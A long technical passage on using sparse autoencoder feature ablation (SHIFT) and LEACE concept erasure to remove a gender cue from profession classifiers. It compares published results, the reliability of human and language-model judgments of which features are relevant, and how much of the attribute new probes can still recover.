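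These experiments came before LEACE. LEACE removes only one direction for a two-valued cue, so it can't destroy all the information in a representation as repeated projection can. But that direction is still skewed, for a similar reason. When more women than men are nurses, the difference between the average representations of women and men includes some information about nursing.

SHIFT should do well on the same test, although nobody seems to have run it. If a classifier doesn't use gender, gender features don't affect its answers, so they don't enter the circuit and SHIFT would have little to ablate.

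### An eraser fitted on other text

A researcher could fit LEACE on other text with gender labels, such as biographies of journalists and architects, and apply it to the professors and nurses before retraining the probe. This is a practical middle case between using only the ambiguous set and using fully labelled biographies, because it requires gender labels but no biographies of female professors or male nurses.

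This works in the toy example if gender and nursing content are independent in the other text. Then $\delta = (1, 0)$, and LEACE removes only $g$. The ambiguous biographies still differ in $p$, so the retrained classifier learns to use $p$. The other text can contain some correlation between gender and nursing content. With $\beta = 0.22$, the eraser would also shift $p$ slightly against women, but the retrained classifier would still classify all four groups correctly.

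Concept erasure may work less well on real activations, because its guarantee holds only for the text used to fit the eraser and gender may be represented differently in other text. An eraser fitted on text full of first names might miss pronouns. Any gender signal that remains predicts profession perfectly in the ambiguous set, so the classifier could learn to use it again during retraining.

Marks and colleagues did not run LEACE on the ambiguous set, where it had to fail, or in this middle case, and no one else seems to have published results for the middle case on this task. LEACE would be a reasonable alternative to SHIFT there, because gender labels are easy to derive from pronouns. Labels for a cue such as irony would be much harder to get.

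Feature ablation avoids the need for cue labels only if the features are chosen without them. The automated benchmark of Karvonen and colleagues uses cue labels to help choose the features, so its version of ablation requires the same information as LEACE but lacks LEACE's guarantee.

### A direct comparison on document embeddings

The closest published comparison between SAE features and LEACE concerns a different kind of cue: the language of a document or, in some collections, its source. *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?* (Kiepura, Ash and colleagues, 2026) studies embeddings that represent each document as a single vector for search. A French ruling should lie close to its German translation, but embeddings also encode language, which pulls the two apart.

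They trained an SAE on the embeddings, clustered the documents automatically, and picked the 32 features most closely associated with the clusters, without using labels for the cue. They then gave LEACE each embedding's coordinates along the 32 feature directions as the concept to erase. For comparison, they ran LEACE with the true labels and with the clusters as labels. They also removed the directions in which the embeddings vary most (principal components) until the total change matched that of the SAE method.

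The table covers Swiss legal texts in three languages and US Supreme Court documents from three sources. "Cue" is how well a new linear probe can still identify the language or source, measured by AUC (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). "Search" is how often the matching document appears in the top ten results.

| Method | Swiss: cue | Swiss: search | Supreme Court: cue | Supreme Court: search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
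| No erasure | 0.999 | 49.2% | 0.999 | 62.6% |
| LEACE, true labels | 0.577 | 96.9% | 0.615 | 80.0% |
| LEACE, cluster labels | 0.577 | 96.9% | 0.699 | 78.7% |
| LEACE, 32 SAE directions | 0.616 | 91.4% | 0.727 | 77.4% |
| Same SAE directions, simply removed | 0.998 | 89.4% | 0.995 | 74.6% |
| Principal components, matched change | 0.600 | 88.2% | 0.677 | 77.4% |

LEACE with true labels did best on both measures in both collections. On the Swiss texts, automatic clustering did equally well because the clusters matched the languages. The SAE added little. Choosing 32 of its features at random gave cue scores of 0.630 and 0.742, barely worse than choosing them by their association with the clusters. Choosing them with the true labels improved the scores by at most 0.005.

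The most relevant row for SHIFT is the one in which Kiepura and colleagues simply removed the 32 SAE directions. Ordinary ablation of the same features could not hide the cue any better, because the information outside those directions was enough to identify the language almost perfectly. LEACE does better with the same features because it also removes anything that varies with them. Still, removing the directions improved search on the Swiss texts from 49.2% to 89.4%, so a cue can lose much of its influence while remaining detectable.

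Unlike in SHIFT, Kiepura and colleagues did not inspect the features or use a classifier's circuit to narrow them down, and the SAE was trained on finished embeddings rather than on the layers of a language model. They also did not test the case SHIFT is designed for, where the cue is correlated with the content.

On five unfamiliar legal search tasks, the SAE-based erasers lowered a standard ranking score, which ranges from 0 to 1, by 0.007 to 0.020, about as much as removing principal components did. These tests measured only side effects, not whether an eraser fitted on one collection removes the cue from another.

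### Which method suits which data

The table's last column gives profession accuracy for Pythia and Gemma on the balanced set of professors and nurses. Most cells are empty because no one has run the methods on the same task. The 50% for LEACE follows from the argument above.

| Method | Cue labels | Examples that break the correlation | SAE and human time | Guarantee | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
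| SHIFT with retraining | None | None | SAE, and a person to read 67 or 46 features | None | 93.1%, 95.0% |
| Retraining the probe on balanced data | To balance the groups | As many as there are typical examples | None | Cue does not predict the training labels | 93.0%, 95.0% |
| Group reweighting | Yes | A few | None | The same, after weighting | – |
| Inferring the groups | None | A few, unlabelled | None | Finds the groups if the simplified model holds | – |
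| LEACE on the ambiguous set, with retraining | Same as the task labels | None | None | No linear probe finds gender, or profession | 50%, 50% |
| LEACE fitted on other text | Yes, on that text | None | None | Linear probes, on that text only | – |
| LEACE within each profession | Yes | Yes | None | No linear gender signal within a profession | – |

Retraining is the better choice when examples that break the correlation are available. Even a few help when combined with reweighting, and researchers can sometimes write them themselves. Kumar and colleagues recommend making pairs of texts that differ only in the spurious cue and training the classifier to treat both alike.

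Erasure is better for keeping other people from reading an attribute, as when a hospital shares embeddings of its X-rays. The nonlinear methods offer the strongest protection, while SHIFT offers no guarantee. If the attribute is strongly associated with the task, erasing it within each task label does less damage.

When no such examples exist but the cue is known and easy to label in other text, LEACE fitted on that text is worth trying before SHIFT. It is untested here, but it needs only averages and a covariance matrix. SHIFT makes most sense when nobody has labels for the cue or knows yet what it is. Its success then depends on whether the person reading the features recognises the cue.

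## Can people and language models tell which features are irrelevant?

Someone sorting features for SHIFT judges whether each feature is interpretable (a short description fits it), what it represents, and whether it is relevant to the classifier's task. For example, they might decide that the Pythia feature that fires on "nurse" and "RN" is interpretable, represents nursing, and is relevant to classifying professions. A feature for "she" is just as easy to describe, but they would judge it irrelevant. Researchers have tested the first two kinds of judgment fairly often but have hardly tested judgments of relevance, which determine what SHIFT ablates.

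### Ratings of interpretability

Marks and colleagues had machine learning researchers from the ARENA Slack channel rate features. Each rater saw the tokens that activated a feature most strongly, the tokens whose probabilities changed most when the feature was ablated, and passages shaded by activation. Raters described the feature, then scored its interpretability and semantic complexity from 0 to 100. The table gives the average interpretability scores. The lower two rows each cover the 30 units with the largest effects.

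| How the units were chosen | Neurons | SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 32.6 | 52.8 |
| Effect on a grammar task | 30.2 | 62.3 |
| Effect on the profession classifier | 36.0 | 81.5 |

The SAE features that matter to the profession classifier scored 81.5, almost 30 points higher than random ones. Many of the features that matter detect pronouns and names, which are easy to recognise, so the high score may be due as much to this cue as to the SAE. If a classifier relied on irony, its circuit would probably be harder to interpret.

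A high score means that a rater found a feature easy to understand, but the rater could still be wrong about it. Marks and colleagues noticed that raters often described a topic, such as "text about politics", and overlooked grammar, such as "plural nouns". For *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), two of the researchers rated 30 features from each of their SAEs and warned of errors in both directions. For instance, raters could miss abstract features, which are hard to spot in the usual displays of examples.

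### Relevance labels from people

Marks and colleagues judged for themselves which features in their circuits were relevant. The evidence that they judged well is indirect. Before retraining, their selection did as well on Pythia as one made with gender labels and somewhat worse on Gemma, but the two selections overlapped too much for this to be a strong test. They were also cautious in their notes on individual features, writing that the feature for female-related words "probably" contributes to the gender bias and that the nursing feature "probably" relates to profession.

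They warn that labels may vary between annotators but report no measure of agreement for the relevance step, so we don't know whether a second person would have chosen the same 55 Pythia features.

Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021) asked ordinary people a similar question in an earlier and much larger study, *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*. They replaced the last layer of an image classifier with a sparse one, so that each class depended on a few dozen internal features instead of 2,048, and picked 1,000 pairs of classes that shared a feature. For each pair, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, saw the three images from each class that activated the feature most. The workers said whether all six images had a pattern in common, described it, and marked for each class whether it was part of the object or of its surroundings.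 Five people did each task, and a majority vote, weighted by their confidence, decided the answer.

Showing images from two classes helps to isolate the feature, because three xylophones and three ice lollies have far less in common than six xylophones. Workers could identify the pattern in 20% more cases with the sparse layer than with the ordinary one. In a separate test, workers saw five of the features used for a class, without its name, and chose which of three images the model would score highest for that class. They were right 63% of the time with the sparse layer and 36% with the ordinary one, compared with 33% for guessing.

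Wong and colleagues counted a pattern as spurious if it belonged to the surroundings, because people can easily check this. But the surroundings may still be relevant. The workers marked water as spurious for the class "snorkel", and adding water to other pictures made the classifier predict "snorkel", so the classifier did use water. Whether it should is debatable, since people use snorkels in water. Even this rough rule can't be applied to biographies, because a pronoun and a job title both describe the same person.

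In the same paper, inspection revealed a cue in an unexpected form. Other researchers had retrained a classifier of toxic comments so that it would stop treating words for religions, nationalities and sexual identities as signs of toxicity. Wong and colleagues looked at the words that activated its features and found that it now treated identity words as strong evidence that a comment was harmless. Identity words made up 43% of the words displayed for the non-toxic features. Adding "christianity" to comments that the sparse version of the classifier had correctly called toxic changed its answer 74.4% of the time. Identity words were already suspected, but finding the bias did not require knowing its direction in advance.

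### A language model as the judge

Karvonen and colleagues replaced the human inspector with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic. It scored every feature from 0 to 4 against each concept in a list, such as "gender", "professor" and "nurse". A 4 meant that most of the evidence was clearly related to the concept, and a 1 meant that no example was directly related but single tokens might be distantly related. The researchers labelled 60 examples by hand, read the cases where the model disagreed with them, and adjusted the prompt. The model still tended to give 0 to some related features, so they counted any score of 1 or more as related.

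After the adjustments, the agreement between the judge and the human labels, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession. Kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases in which the two raters agree, and $p_e$ is the share in which they would agree if each kept their own rate of "yes" answers but gave them at random. A kappa of 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Suppose that a person and a judge sort 60 features by whether they relate to gender, with these invented results:

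| | Judge: related | Judge: unrelated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person: related | 7 | 8 | 15 |
| Person: unrelated | 3 | 42 | 45 |
| Total | 10 | 50 | 60 |

The person and the judge agree on 49 of the 60 features, or 82%. But the person answers "related" a quarter of the time and the judge a sixth of the time, so the agreement expected by chance is $\frac{1}{4}\cdot\frac{1}{6} + \frac{3}{4}\cdot\frac{5}{6} = 0.67$. Kappa is therefore $(0.82 - 0.67)/(1 - 0.67)$, or about 0.45.

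In this example, the judge misses 8 of the 15 gender features. Other tables can produce the same kappa with fewer misses, so the example doesn't give the real error rate. But it shows that a judge can miss more than half of the features it is supposed to find and still reach a kappa of 0.44, which Karvonen and colleagues consider reasonable. They also tuned the prompt on the 60 labelled examples and don't mention testing it on others, so agreement on new features may well be lower.

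The effect of a miss depends on which features the judge is looking for. In the version closest to SHIFT, the procedure ablates the features the judge labels as unrelated to profession, so a miss ablates a useful profession feature. If the judge were picking out gender features to ablate, a miss would leave part of the gender cue in place.

The judge only decides what a feature is related to. Karvonen and colleagues had already decided what the classifier should depend on when they named gender as the cue. The prompt also sets a loose standard for "related". One worked example gives a feature for television and radio words a 4 for "filmmaker". By that standard, the judge could also count a feature for women as related to "nurse".

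*Less is Enough* (2026), which uses SAE features to create varied training data, comes closer to automating the judgment of relevance. A language model summarises the ten text spans that most activate a feature, then checks the summary in a separate conversation. Features rated below "Maybe" for relevance to the task, under a rubric written by people, count as irrelevant. But the paper defines a feature as irrelevant if it has no clear semantic correlation with the task. That definition would be risky for removing cues, because an unintended cue is often associated with the task in meaning as well as in the data.

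Karvonen and colleagues also compared their SAEs' debiasing scores with and without the judge's filter and found a correlation of 0.81, so a researcher who only wants a quick ranking of SAEs can often skip the judge. The correlation is not evidence that the judge is accurate, because both scores start from the same shortlists of features, and a judge that dropped a few features at random might leave the ranking much the same. Both scores could also be wrong despite agreeing, since Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found that the debiasing score can fall as an SAE trains.

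### How accurate are automated descriptions?

A person who relies on a written description of a feature also needs the description to be correct. In the usual test, a language model uses the description to predict which new passages activate the feature. Chanin measured an average score of 0.84 out of 1 on this test for a widely used Gemma-2-2B SAE, and repeating the test barely changed the score.

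People seem to answer this test much as language models do. For *C²R* (2026), three people and GPT-5-mini made the same kind of predictions for 30 features, and their answers matched 97.3% of the time. This figure is not corrected for chance, so it can't be compared with the kappas above. The scores derived from the two sets of answers correlated at 0.74.

The test can be too easy for SHIFT's purposes. If the comparison passages are unrelated web text, the description "women working in hospitals" will predict activations well whether the feature responds to women or to hospitals, and SHIFT depends on distinguishing the two.

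*From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a harder test. A language model wrote passages that should activate the feature if its description was right, and similar passages that should not. The paper's new system, DAFI, is an agent that revises its descriptions for up to ten rounds. It scored 91.4% on 100 features of Gemma-2-2B, compared with 78.3% for an earlier system called SAGE. DAFI's score is probably too high, because the agent used this same score to decide what to revise.

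Experts who checked descriptions by eye judged them less favorably. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had three interpretability researchers assess automated descriptions of features from one layer of Gemma-2-9B. Each gave a final verdict on between 85 and 106 features, usually taking around a minute per judgment, and a classifier extended the verdicts to the rest of the 16,384 features. By this estimate, the descriptions fitted 45% to 51% of the features. Another 43% to 46% had no coherent pattern to describe.

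These percentages are rough. Kim and colleagues compared the verdicts with a reference set of 233 features, which one of the authors labelled with help from Claude Opus 4.8. They used macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed and incorrect labels and weights each category equally. The experts' verdicts scored 0.60 to 0.65, but the classifier's extensions scored 0.23 to 0.29. Kim and colleagues note that the reference set over-represents features that are difficult for the classifier. It also reflects one author's reading of the categories.

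The experts agreed with one another at kappas of 0.48 to 0.66, apparently measured on the few features that more than one of them had labelled. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's agreement with people was similar, although the questions were different. Some of the disagreement between a language model and a person may therefore be no worse than the disagreement between two people.

People did have an advantage in recognising incoherent features. When Kim and colleagues replaced the experts with fixed cut-offs on automated scores, the procedure labelled 58% of these features "well explained" and correctly identified only 10%, whereas the experts identified 67% to 87%.

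These results cover all the features in a layer, while an inspector using SHIFT sees only those in a classifier's circuit. Ratings from Marks and colleagues suggest that circuit features are easier to understand than random ones, so the inspector should meet fewer incoherent features than these experts did.

### How a description goes wrong

Descriptions of features are often based on the passages that activate them most strongly, which can hide weaker uses. Suppose a feature has activation 8 on "nurse" and 2 on "she". The five strongest passages all contain "nurse", so a judge would call it a nursing feature and keep it. But a biography might contain "nurse" once and "she" five times. The classifier averages activations over tokens, so "she" contributes 10 to the sum and "nurse" contributes 8, which means more than half of the feature's average activation on this biography comes from a word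 that indicates gender.

*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) asked human raters to explain a feature's highest activations in particular, whereas *Jumping Ahead* (2024) gave its five raters examples from the whole range of activations. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) automates the broader approach with a language model, which writes a description from documents in several bands of activation, including documents where the feature is inactive. The model then tests the description by using it to predict the bands of 50 documents. SHIFT could also show the inspector the tokens in the biographies themselves where a feature affects the classifier most, since it already calculates those effects.

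The text that activates a feature may also differ from the text it promotes. Liu and colleagues studied 215 features of Gemma-2-2B for which they had good descriptions of both, and found that the two expressed different concepts in 70.7% of cases. One feature fires on words about tourism and promotes destinations such as Malibu and Kauai. Another fires on "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst", which has no evident connection to it. This percentage overstates the problem, because many of the differences are small. For example, a feature that fires on legal citations and promotes "statutes" counts as a mismatch, but either description would give an inspector the right idea.

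A feature that fires on "she" and promotes "nurse" would be hard to judge, because the passages suggest gender and the promoted words suggest profession. For a classifier, the passages should usually count for more. The feature's activation depends on whether the text contains "she", so that is the information it gives the probe. The promoted words describe the feature's effect on the language model's next-word predictions, which the probe never uses. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) makes a related distinction between claims that a feature predicts sentiment, that it is useful for steering sentiment, and that it plays a part in the model's own decision about sentiment, each of which needs its own test.

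Reading a description first can also bias the reader. One expert in the study by Kim and colleagues saw that the automated descriptions of a feature centred on "missing", looked for that idea in the passages, found little and rejected the descriptions. The expert later noticed phrases such as "citation omitted" and accepted the descriptions, and reversed two other verdicts in the same way. People who know that gender is the planted cue have a stronger expectation, so they could easily see gender in an ambiguous feature.

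Judging features one at a time misses some errors. In the same study, one feature fired on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but apparently not on "state", which had its own feature. Ablating the first feature to remove all such words would leave "state" behind. A feature that seems to cover all female pronouns could likewise miss one.

### When a feature carries both the cue and the evidence

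Even a perfect description may not settle whether a feature is relevant. Suppose that a feature fires on caring language, such as "compassionate" and "supportive", with these invented average activations:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Professors | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The ambiguous set contains only female nurses and male professors, and the feature differs by 0.8 between them. Profession accounts for 0.5 of this and gender for 0.3, but the training data can't be used to separate the two. If the inspector keeps the feature, the classifier gets useful evidence about profession, but it also rates female professors as more nurse-like than male ones. Ablating the feature removes this gender bias, but also removes the evidence about profession.

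The gender difference might arise because the feature responds to female words as well as caring ones, in which case the two are mixed inside the model. The inspector can test this without labelled biographies by changing "she" to "he" in a few sentences and checking whether the feature's activation falls. If it does, a better dictionary might split the two meanings into separate features.

Alternatively, the feature might respond only to caring words, which people might use more often when they write about women. Changing the pronouns would then have no effect on the feature, and "caring language" would be a complete and accurate description of it. Whether to ablate it would depend on what the classifier is for, so a better SAE or a better judge would not settle the question.

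Bell and Wang's survey found four common reasons for calling a correlation spurious, and all four can apply to one case they discuss. A classifier meant to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays had learned to recognise a metal token that technicians place on the patient, in slightly different positions at different hospitals. The token has nothing to do with the lungs, its position may not be informative at a new hospital, a doctor wouldn't use it for a diagnosis, and relying on it could harm patients.

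The four reasons for calling a feature irrelevant don't all apply to the caring feature. Caring is relevant to nursing, and a human reader would probably take it as a hint. Whether the pattern holds in new biographies depends on who writes them. But using the feature makes the classifier more likely to misclassify female professors and male nurses. That harm is a good reason to ablate it in a hiring tool, though keeping it could be reasonable when sorting an archive where mistakes do little harm. Two inspectors could therefore understand the feature equally well and still label it differently, so a low kappa between them would not mean that either had misread it.

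An inspector who can't decide whether some features are relevant can measure how much the decision matters by retraining the classifier with those features on, then with them off, and counting how many ordinary, unlabelled biographies change class. For professors and nurses, ablating every doubtful feature seems to do little harm, since the retrained Gemma classifier did well with only three of its 46 circuit features left on. It could do much more harm for professions that are harder to tell apart.

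## How much of the removed attribute remains?

Ablation could leave some information about gender even if every feature were judged correctly, and the published results don't measure how much remains. After SHIFT with retraining, the Pythia profession classifier's answers matched the gender labels 52.0% of the time, close to the ideal 50%. But a new probe trained on the same activations to predict gender might still be very accurate.

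### Ignoring an attribute and lacking it

A classifier can ignore gender, meaning its answers don't depend on it, even when the activations contain information about gender. This is possible because the classifier turns 512 numbers into one score and can give zero weight to the direction that carries gender. The activations lack information about gender if no classifier can predict gender from them, regardless of how it is trained. Leakage is the information about a removed attribute that a new probe can still recover.

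If a hiring tool outputs only a profession, its classifier just has to ignore gender. A company that gives the activations to other people needs them to contain no gender information, since it can't control what those people train. Retraining after SHIFT falls between these cases, because the retrained probe could use any gender information left in the activations. The 52.0% shows that it made little use of any that remained.

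The information a probe can read from a model's activations can be quite different from the information the model uses, as Tiwari, Davis and colleagues found in *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026). They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer factual statements incorrectly, and studied a probe that predicts whether a statement is true. They ranked 16,384 SAE features by how closely each feature's direction matched the probe's weights, and again by how strongly the model's choice between "True" and "False" responded to each feature. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

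When Tiwari and colleagues ablated 16 features that ranked highly on both lists, 13% of the model's answers changed. Ablating 16 that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6%, and ablating random features changed 1%. But the probe's output changed about five times as much when they ablated the probe-only features as when they ablated the shared ones. Similarly, ablating the gender features that a profession classifier uses may have little effect on a probe that reads gender from other features.

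A test that keeps the old probe can't detect leakage. *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes such a test on a probe that recognises actions in videos. For one type of SAE, zeroing the ten features with the largest probe weights cut accuracy from 20.2% to 10.9%. This shows that the probe depended on those features, which was the purpose of the test, but a new probe might have recovered much of the lost accuracy from the remaining features.

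### A numerical example

A feature can match gender closely and still leave a readable trace when somebody ablates it. Suppose that gender adds $2u$ to the activation of every woman's biography and nothing to a man's, where $u$ is a vector of length 1. A gender feature fires on every woman's biography, and ablating it subtracts $1.8v$. The vector $v$ also has length 1, and its cosine with $u$ is 0.95, so the two directions are about 18 degrees apart. The difference that remains between the average woman and the average man has length

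$$\lVert 2u - 1.8v \rVert = \sqrt{2^2 + 1.8^2 - 2 \cdot 2 \cdot 1.8 \cdot 0.95} = \sqrt{0.40} \approx 0.63$$

The ablation has removed about two thirds of the original gap. Individual biographies also vary around these averages, and we can model this as normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 in each direction. If there are equal numbers of women and men, the best linear probe measures each activation along the remaining difference and puts its cut-off halfway between the averages. Its accuracy is

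$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.63}{2 \times 0.2}\right) \approx 94\%$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The result is very different for someone who keeps the old gender probe, which reads along $u$.

| Gender probe used after the ablation | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Old direction and old cut-off | 50% |
| Old direction, new cut-off | 77% |
| New direction and new cut-off | 94% |

Before the ablation, women average 2 along $u$ and men average 0, so the old probe's cut-off is 1. After the ablation, women average only 0.29, and the probe classifies almost everyone as a man. Most of the remaining difference, 0.56 of it, is perpendicular to $u$. The ablation created this part by subtracting a slightly misdirected vector from the women's activations and nothing from the men's.

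If a profession classifier used a direction orthogonal to both $u$ and $v$, its gender accuracy on a balanced set would stay at 50% throughout. Its score could therefore be ideal even when a new probe identifies gender 94% of the time.

Getting the direction exactly right would not be enough to remove the whole attribute. If $v$ were equal to $u$, subtracting 1.8 instead of 2 would still leave a difference of 0.2, and a new probe would be 69% accurate. SAEs trained with a penalty on total activation, like those for Pythia, tend to underestimate activations in this way because the penalty pulls every activation towards zero. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, measured the effect on a toy model. Refitting the sizes of the active features, without changing which were active, raised them by 22.5% for an SAE with this penalty and hardly changed them for a TopK SAE.

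These accuracies depend heavily on the assumed noise. With noise of 0.6, a new probe would be 95% accurate before the ablation and 70% accurate after it.

### Where gender can survive

The most obvious place for the attribute to remain is the SAE error, because SHIFT never ablates it. Across the Pythia SAEs, the error accounts for 1% to 15% of the variance in the activations, and a readable signal needs very little variance. In the example, with noise of 0.2 in each of Pythia's 512 dimensions, the leftover gender difference makes up about 0.5% of the total variance. The error is therefore large enough to contain such a signal, though this doesn't prove that it does. Marks and colleagues noticed that with better SAEs, error nodes accounted for a smaller share of the total effect in a circuit, so less of the attribute may remain in the error as SAEs improve.

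SHIFT also does not ablate gender features outside the classifier's circuit. Some of these features have effects just below the threshold. Others have no effect because the original classifier gave them no weight, but a new probe could still use them.

The threshold causes more trouble when the dictionary has several narrow features for a concept instead of one broad one, which is called feature splitting. One dictionary might have a single feature for female words, while a larger one has separate features for "she" at the start of a sentence, "her" before a noun, and women's first names. The broad feature might easily pass the threshold while each narrow one falls below it, so the inspector sees none of the narrow ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) argues that an SAE's features are not a uniquely correct set of parts.

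Absorption is harder to notice. *A is for Absorption* (2024) describes it in feature hierarchies, where a general "parent" feature should fire whenever a more specific "child" feature does. Suppose the language model represents "midwife" as the sum of two perpendicular unit vectors, one for female and one for midwifery. An SAE could use two features, each with activation 1, for a total of 2, or a single feature that points halfway between the two vectors, with activation $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. Both options reconstruct the sum perfectly, but the second has a smaller sparsity penalty, so training favours it.

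The general female feature then stays at zero on "midwife", even though it fires on "she" and "her", so ablating it does not change this word's representation. An inspector would probably recognise the combined feature as a sign of nursing and keep it, along with the female direction it contains.

Bal found that a feature can fail to fire without any such hierarchy. The toy model represented 22 known features, and Bal matched each to the closest SAE direction. In a well-trained SAE, two of the 22 matches never fired when the known feature was present, so ablating them did nothing. In a poorly trained one, 17 never fired, including some whose directions matched almost perfectly. In a small check on GPT-2, one of seven matches was inactive in this way. This problem matters most for researchers who choose features by direction alone. If a feature never fires, SHIFT would give it a score of zero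 and leave it out of the circuit, but the information would still be elsewhere in the activation.

Later layers can also recompute gender from the remaining information. If SHIFT ablates the features for "she" in the first layers, the model may still infer gender from a first name or from "husband". SHIFT can ablate features in every layer up to the one the probe reads, which should prevent many of these inferences. But it scores features while all of them are active, so a feature that matters only after others are ablated can get a low score and be left in place.

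Some of the evidence about gender is ordinary career history, such as a degree from a women's college or a specialty with few men. The features that represent these facts need not be gender features. After De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted explicitly gendered words from biographies, classifiers could still predict gender correctly about two thirds of the time. SHIFT might remove some cues that their word list missed, but it would keep the career details that help identify a profession. A new gender probe would therefore probably still do clearly better than chance after SHIFT, although their study used different occupations and models.

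### What the task itself gives away

Part of this remaining information may be impossible to remove without damaging the classifier. He and colleagues distinguish what the task label already reveals about an attribute from what the activations reveal beyond it. They measure prediction by AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random person with the attribute above a random person without it. Someone who knows only the task label can reach

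$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{|\beta|}{2}$$

where $\beta$ is again the share of women who are nurses minus the share of men who are. In the full data, $\beta$ is 0.22, so knowing the profession gives an AUC of 0.61. In the ambiguous set it gives 1. In the balanced set it gives 0.5. A leakage test for SHIFT should therefore use the balanced set, where knowing somebody's profession says nothing about gender.

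An attack that does worse than this formula does not prove that the embeddings are safe. In the chest X-rays of He and colleagues, knowing whether a patient had a collapsed lung predicted a chest tube with an AUC of 0.886, while the best attack on the embeddings after LEACE reached only 0.804. But the embeddings still contained information about the tube beyond the diagnosis. Among patients with the same diagnosis, an attacker could detect the tube with an AUC of 0.771, down from 0.870 before the erasure.

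### What new probes recover

The direct test for SHIFT would be to train new gender probes on the biographies' activations after ablation, but nobody seems to have published one. The nearest evidence on text is the experiment by Kiepura and colleagues, in which a new linear probe still identified a document's language almost perfectly after they removed 32 SAE directions.

*AudioSAE* (Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues, 2026) trained new classifiers after removing SAE features from two speech models, Whisper and HuBERT. The tasks included telling male from female speakers and clean from noisy recordings. For such two-way tasks, between 10 and 150 of the 6,144 features captured most of the relevant information, but removing all of the information required suppressing about 2,000 features. Removing only the 150 best features would therefore leave plenty for a new classifier to learn from.

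These classifiers worked on activations rebuilt from the SAE features, without the SAE error. SHIFT keeps the error, so its activations have one more source of leakage. But gender may be less spread out in text than in a voice, which reveals a speaker's sex through pitch and many other properties at once. Aparin and colleagues believe tens of features are enough to remove a concept like gender from text. The profession experiments can't confirm this, because they measured only whether the classifier still relied on gender.

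The same study shows how easily a weak probe can make removal look complete. In a separate experiment, Aparin and colleagues removed the features that best identified one spoken vowel and retrained a classifier after each removal. With the usual penalty on large weights, the classifier could no longer identify the vowel after 160 to 400 removals, but without the penalty this took more than 1,000. The penalty discourages a classifier from amplifying faint signals, which a leakage test needs to detect. However, the unpenalised classifiers had more features than training recordings, and their fits were unstable.

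The choice of probe matters for supervised erasure too. He et al. used LEACE to erase an attribute from four image models' embeddings of celebrity photographs, then tried to recover it, averaging the results over 85 pairs of attributes.

| Attack after LEACE | AUC |
|---|---|
| Linear probe, tested on the data used to fit LEACE | 0.5 |
| Linear probe, tested on new people | 0.538–0.554 |
| Small neural network, tested on new people | 0.863–0.903 |

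The first result is mathematically guaranteed, so it provides no evidence about new data. The second shows that the linear guarantee holds fairly well for new people. The third shows that most of the information remained available to a nonlinear attacker.

Methods designed to resist nonlinear attacks leave much less of the attribute. Simai and colleagues erased gender from the representations of biographies in several language models besides BERT, then trained new gender classifiers on the result. The classifiers were about 58% accurate for GPT-2, 57% for DeepSeek-LLM-7B and 63% for LLaMA-3.2-1B. Always guessing the more common gender would be about 53.5% accurate. Profession accuracy across all 28 occupations was about 70%, 76% and 81% respectively. These figures are a useful target for SHIFT, though the method that produced them uses gender labels.

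Even a low score applies only to the attackers tested. *TEMPER* (2026), a paper on face recognition, notes that an attribute may still be present when the classifier used during training can't predict it. Some studies in that field test a single classifier, while others report the best of three or four. A reasonable test of SHIFT would train at least a linear probe and a small neural network after the ablation, then test both on new biographies. Running the same probes on the original activations would show how much the ablation changed.

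### Bringing a suppressed concept back

Some researchers look for leftover information by trying to restore the behaviour that an edit suppressed. In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) did this with image generators edited to erase a concept, such as cats. They trained SAEs on the original model and compared their features on matched prompts, such as requests for a cat and a dog in the same setting. They picked a few dozen features whose response to the concept had weakened after the erasure, and added the original response back while the edited model generated new scenes.

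The results varied widely across the 13 concepts and six erasure methods. Bicycles reappeared in 81% to 100% of images, depending on the method, and cats in 10% to 81%. Monet's style never reappeared, but Seurat's did in 55% to 94% of images. Adding random features of the same size usually restored nothing, although with one method it produced bicycles 44% of the time. The figures are somewhat favourable, because Shi and colleagues reported the better of two ways of choosing layers for each combination of concept and method.

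It is unclear how much of each concept survived in the edited model. The added directions came from the original model, so they already contained information about cats. The edited model may have kept its own knowledge of cats, or only the ability to draw what the added directions represented. A failure to restore a concept is also inconclusive, since adding a different direction, or adding the same one more strongly, might have worked.

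Researchers in the Anthropic Fellows program similarly found that most of the unlearning methods they tested, which change a language model's weights to remove specific knowledge, hid the knowledge instead. Other researchers have recovered supposedly unlearned facts with new prompts or further training, and a model that no longer writes the right answer may still pick it from a list.

SHIFT doesn't attempt this kind of removal. It leaves the language model's weights unchanged, so anyone who can switch the ablated features back on can recover the original activations. This is harmless if the developer runs the whole system, but it would be a serious weakness if the developer gave the model to someone who wanted to recover the gender information.

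### Would another dictionary remove the same information?

The list of ablated features applies only to one set of SAEs. Retraining the SAEs from a different random seed would produce different features, and ablating those might leave different traces of gender. Aparin and colleagues compared HuBERT SAEs trained from two seeds. The share of features with a counterpart that fired on mostly the same inputs ranged from 7% in the first layer to 70% in the tenth.

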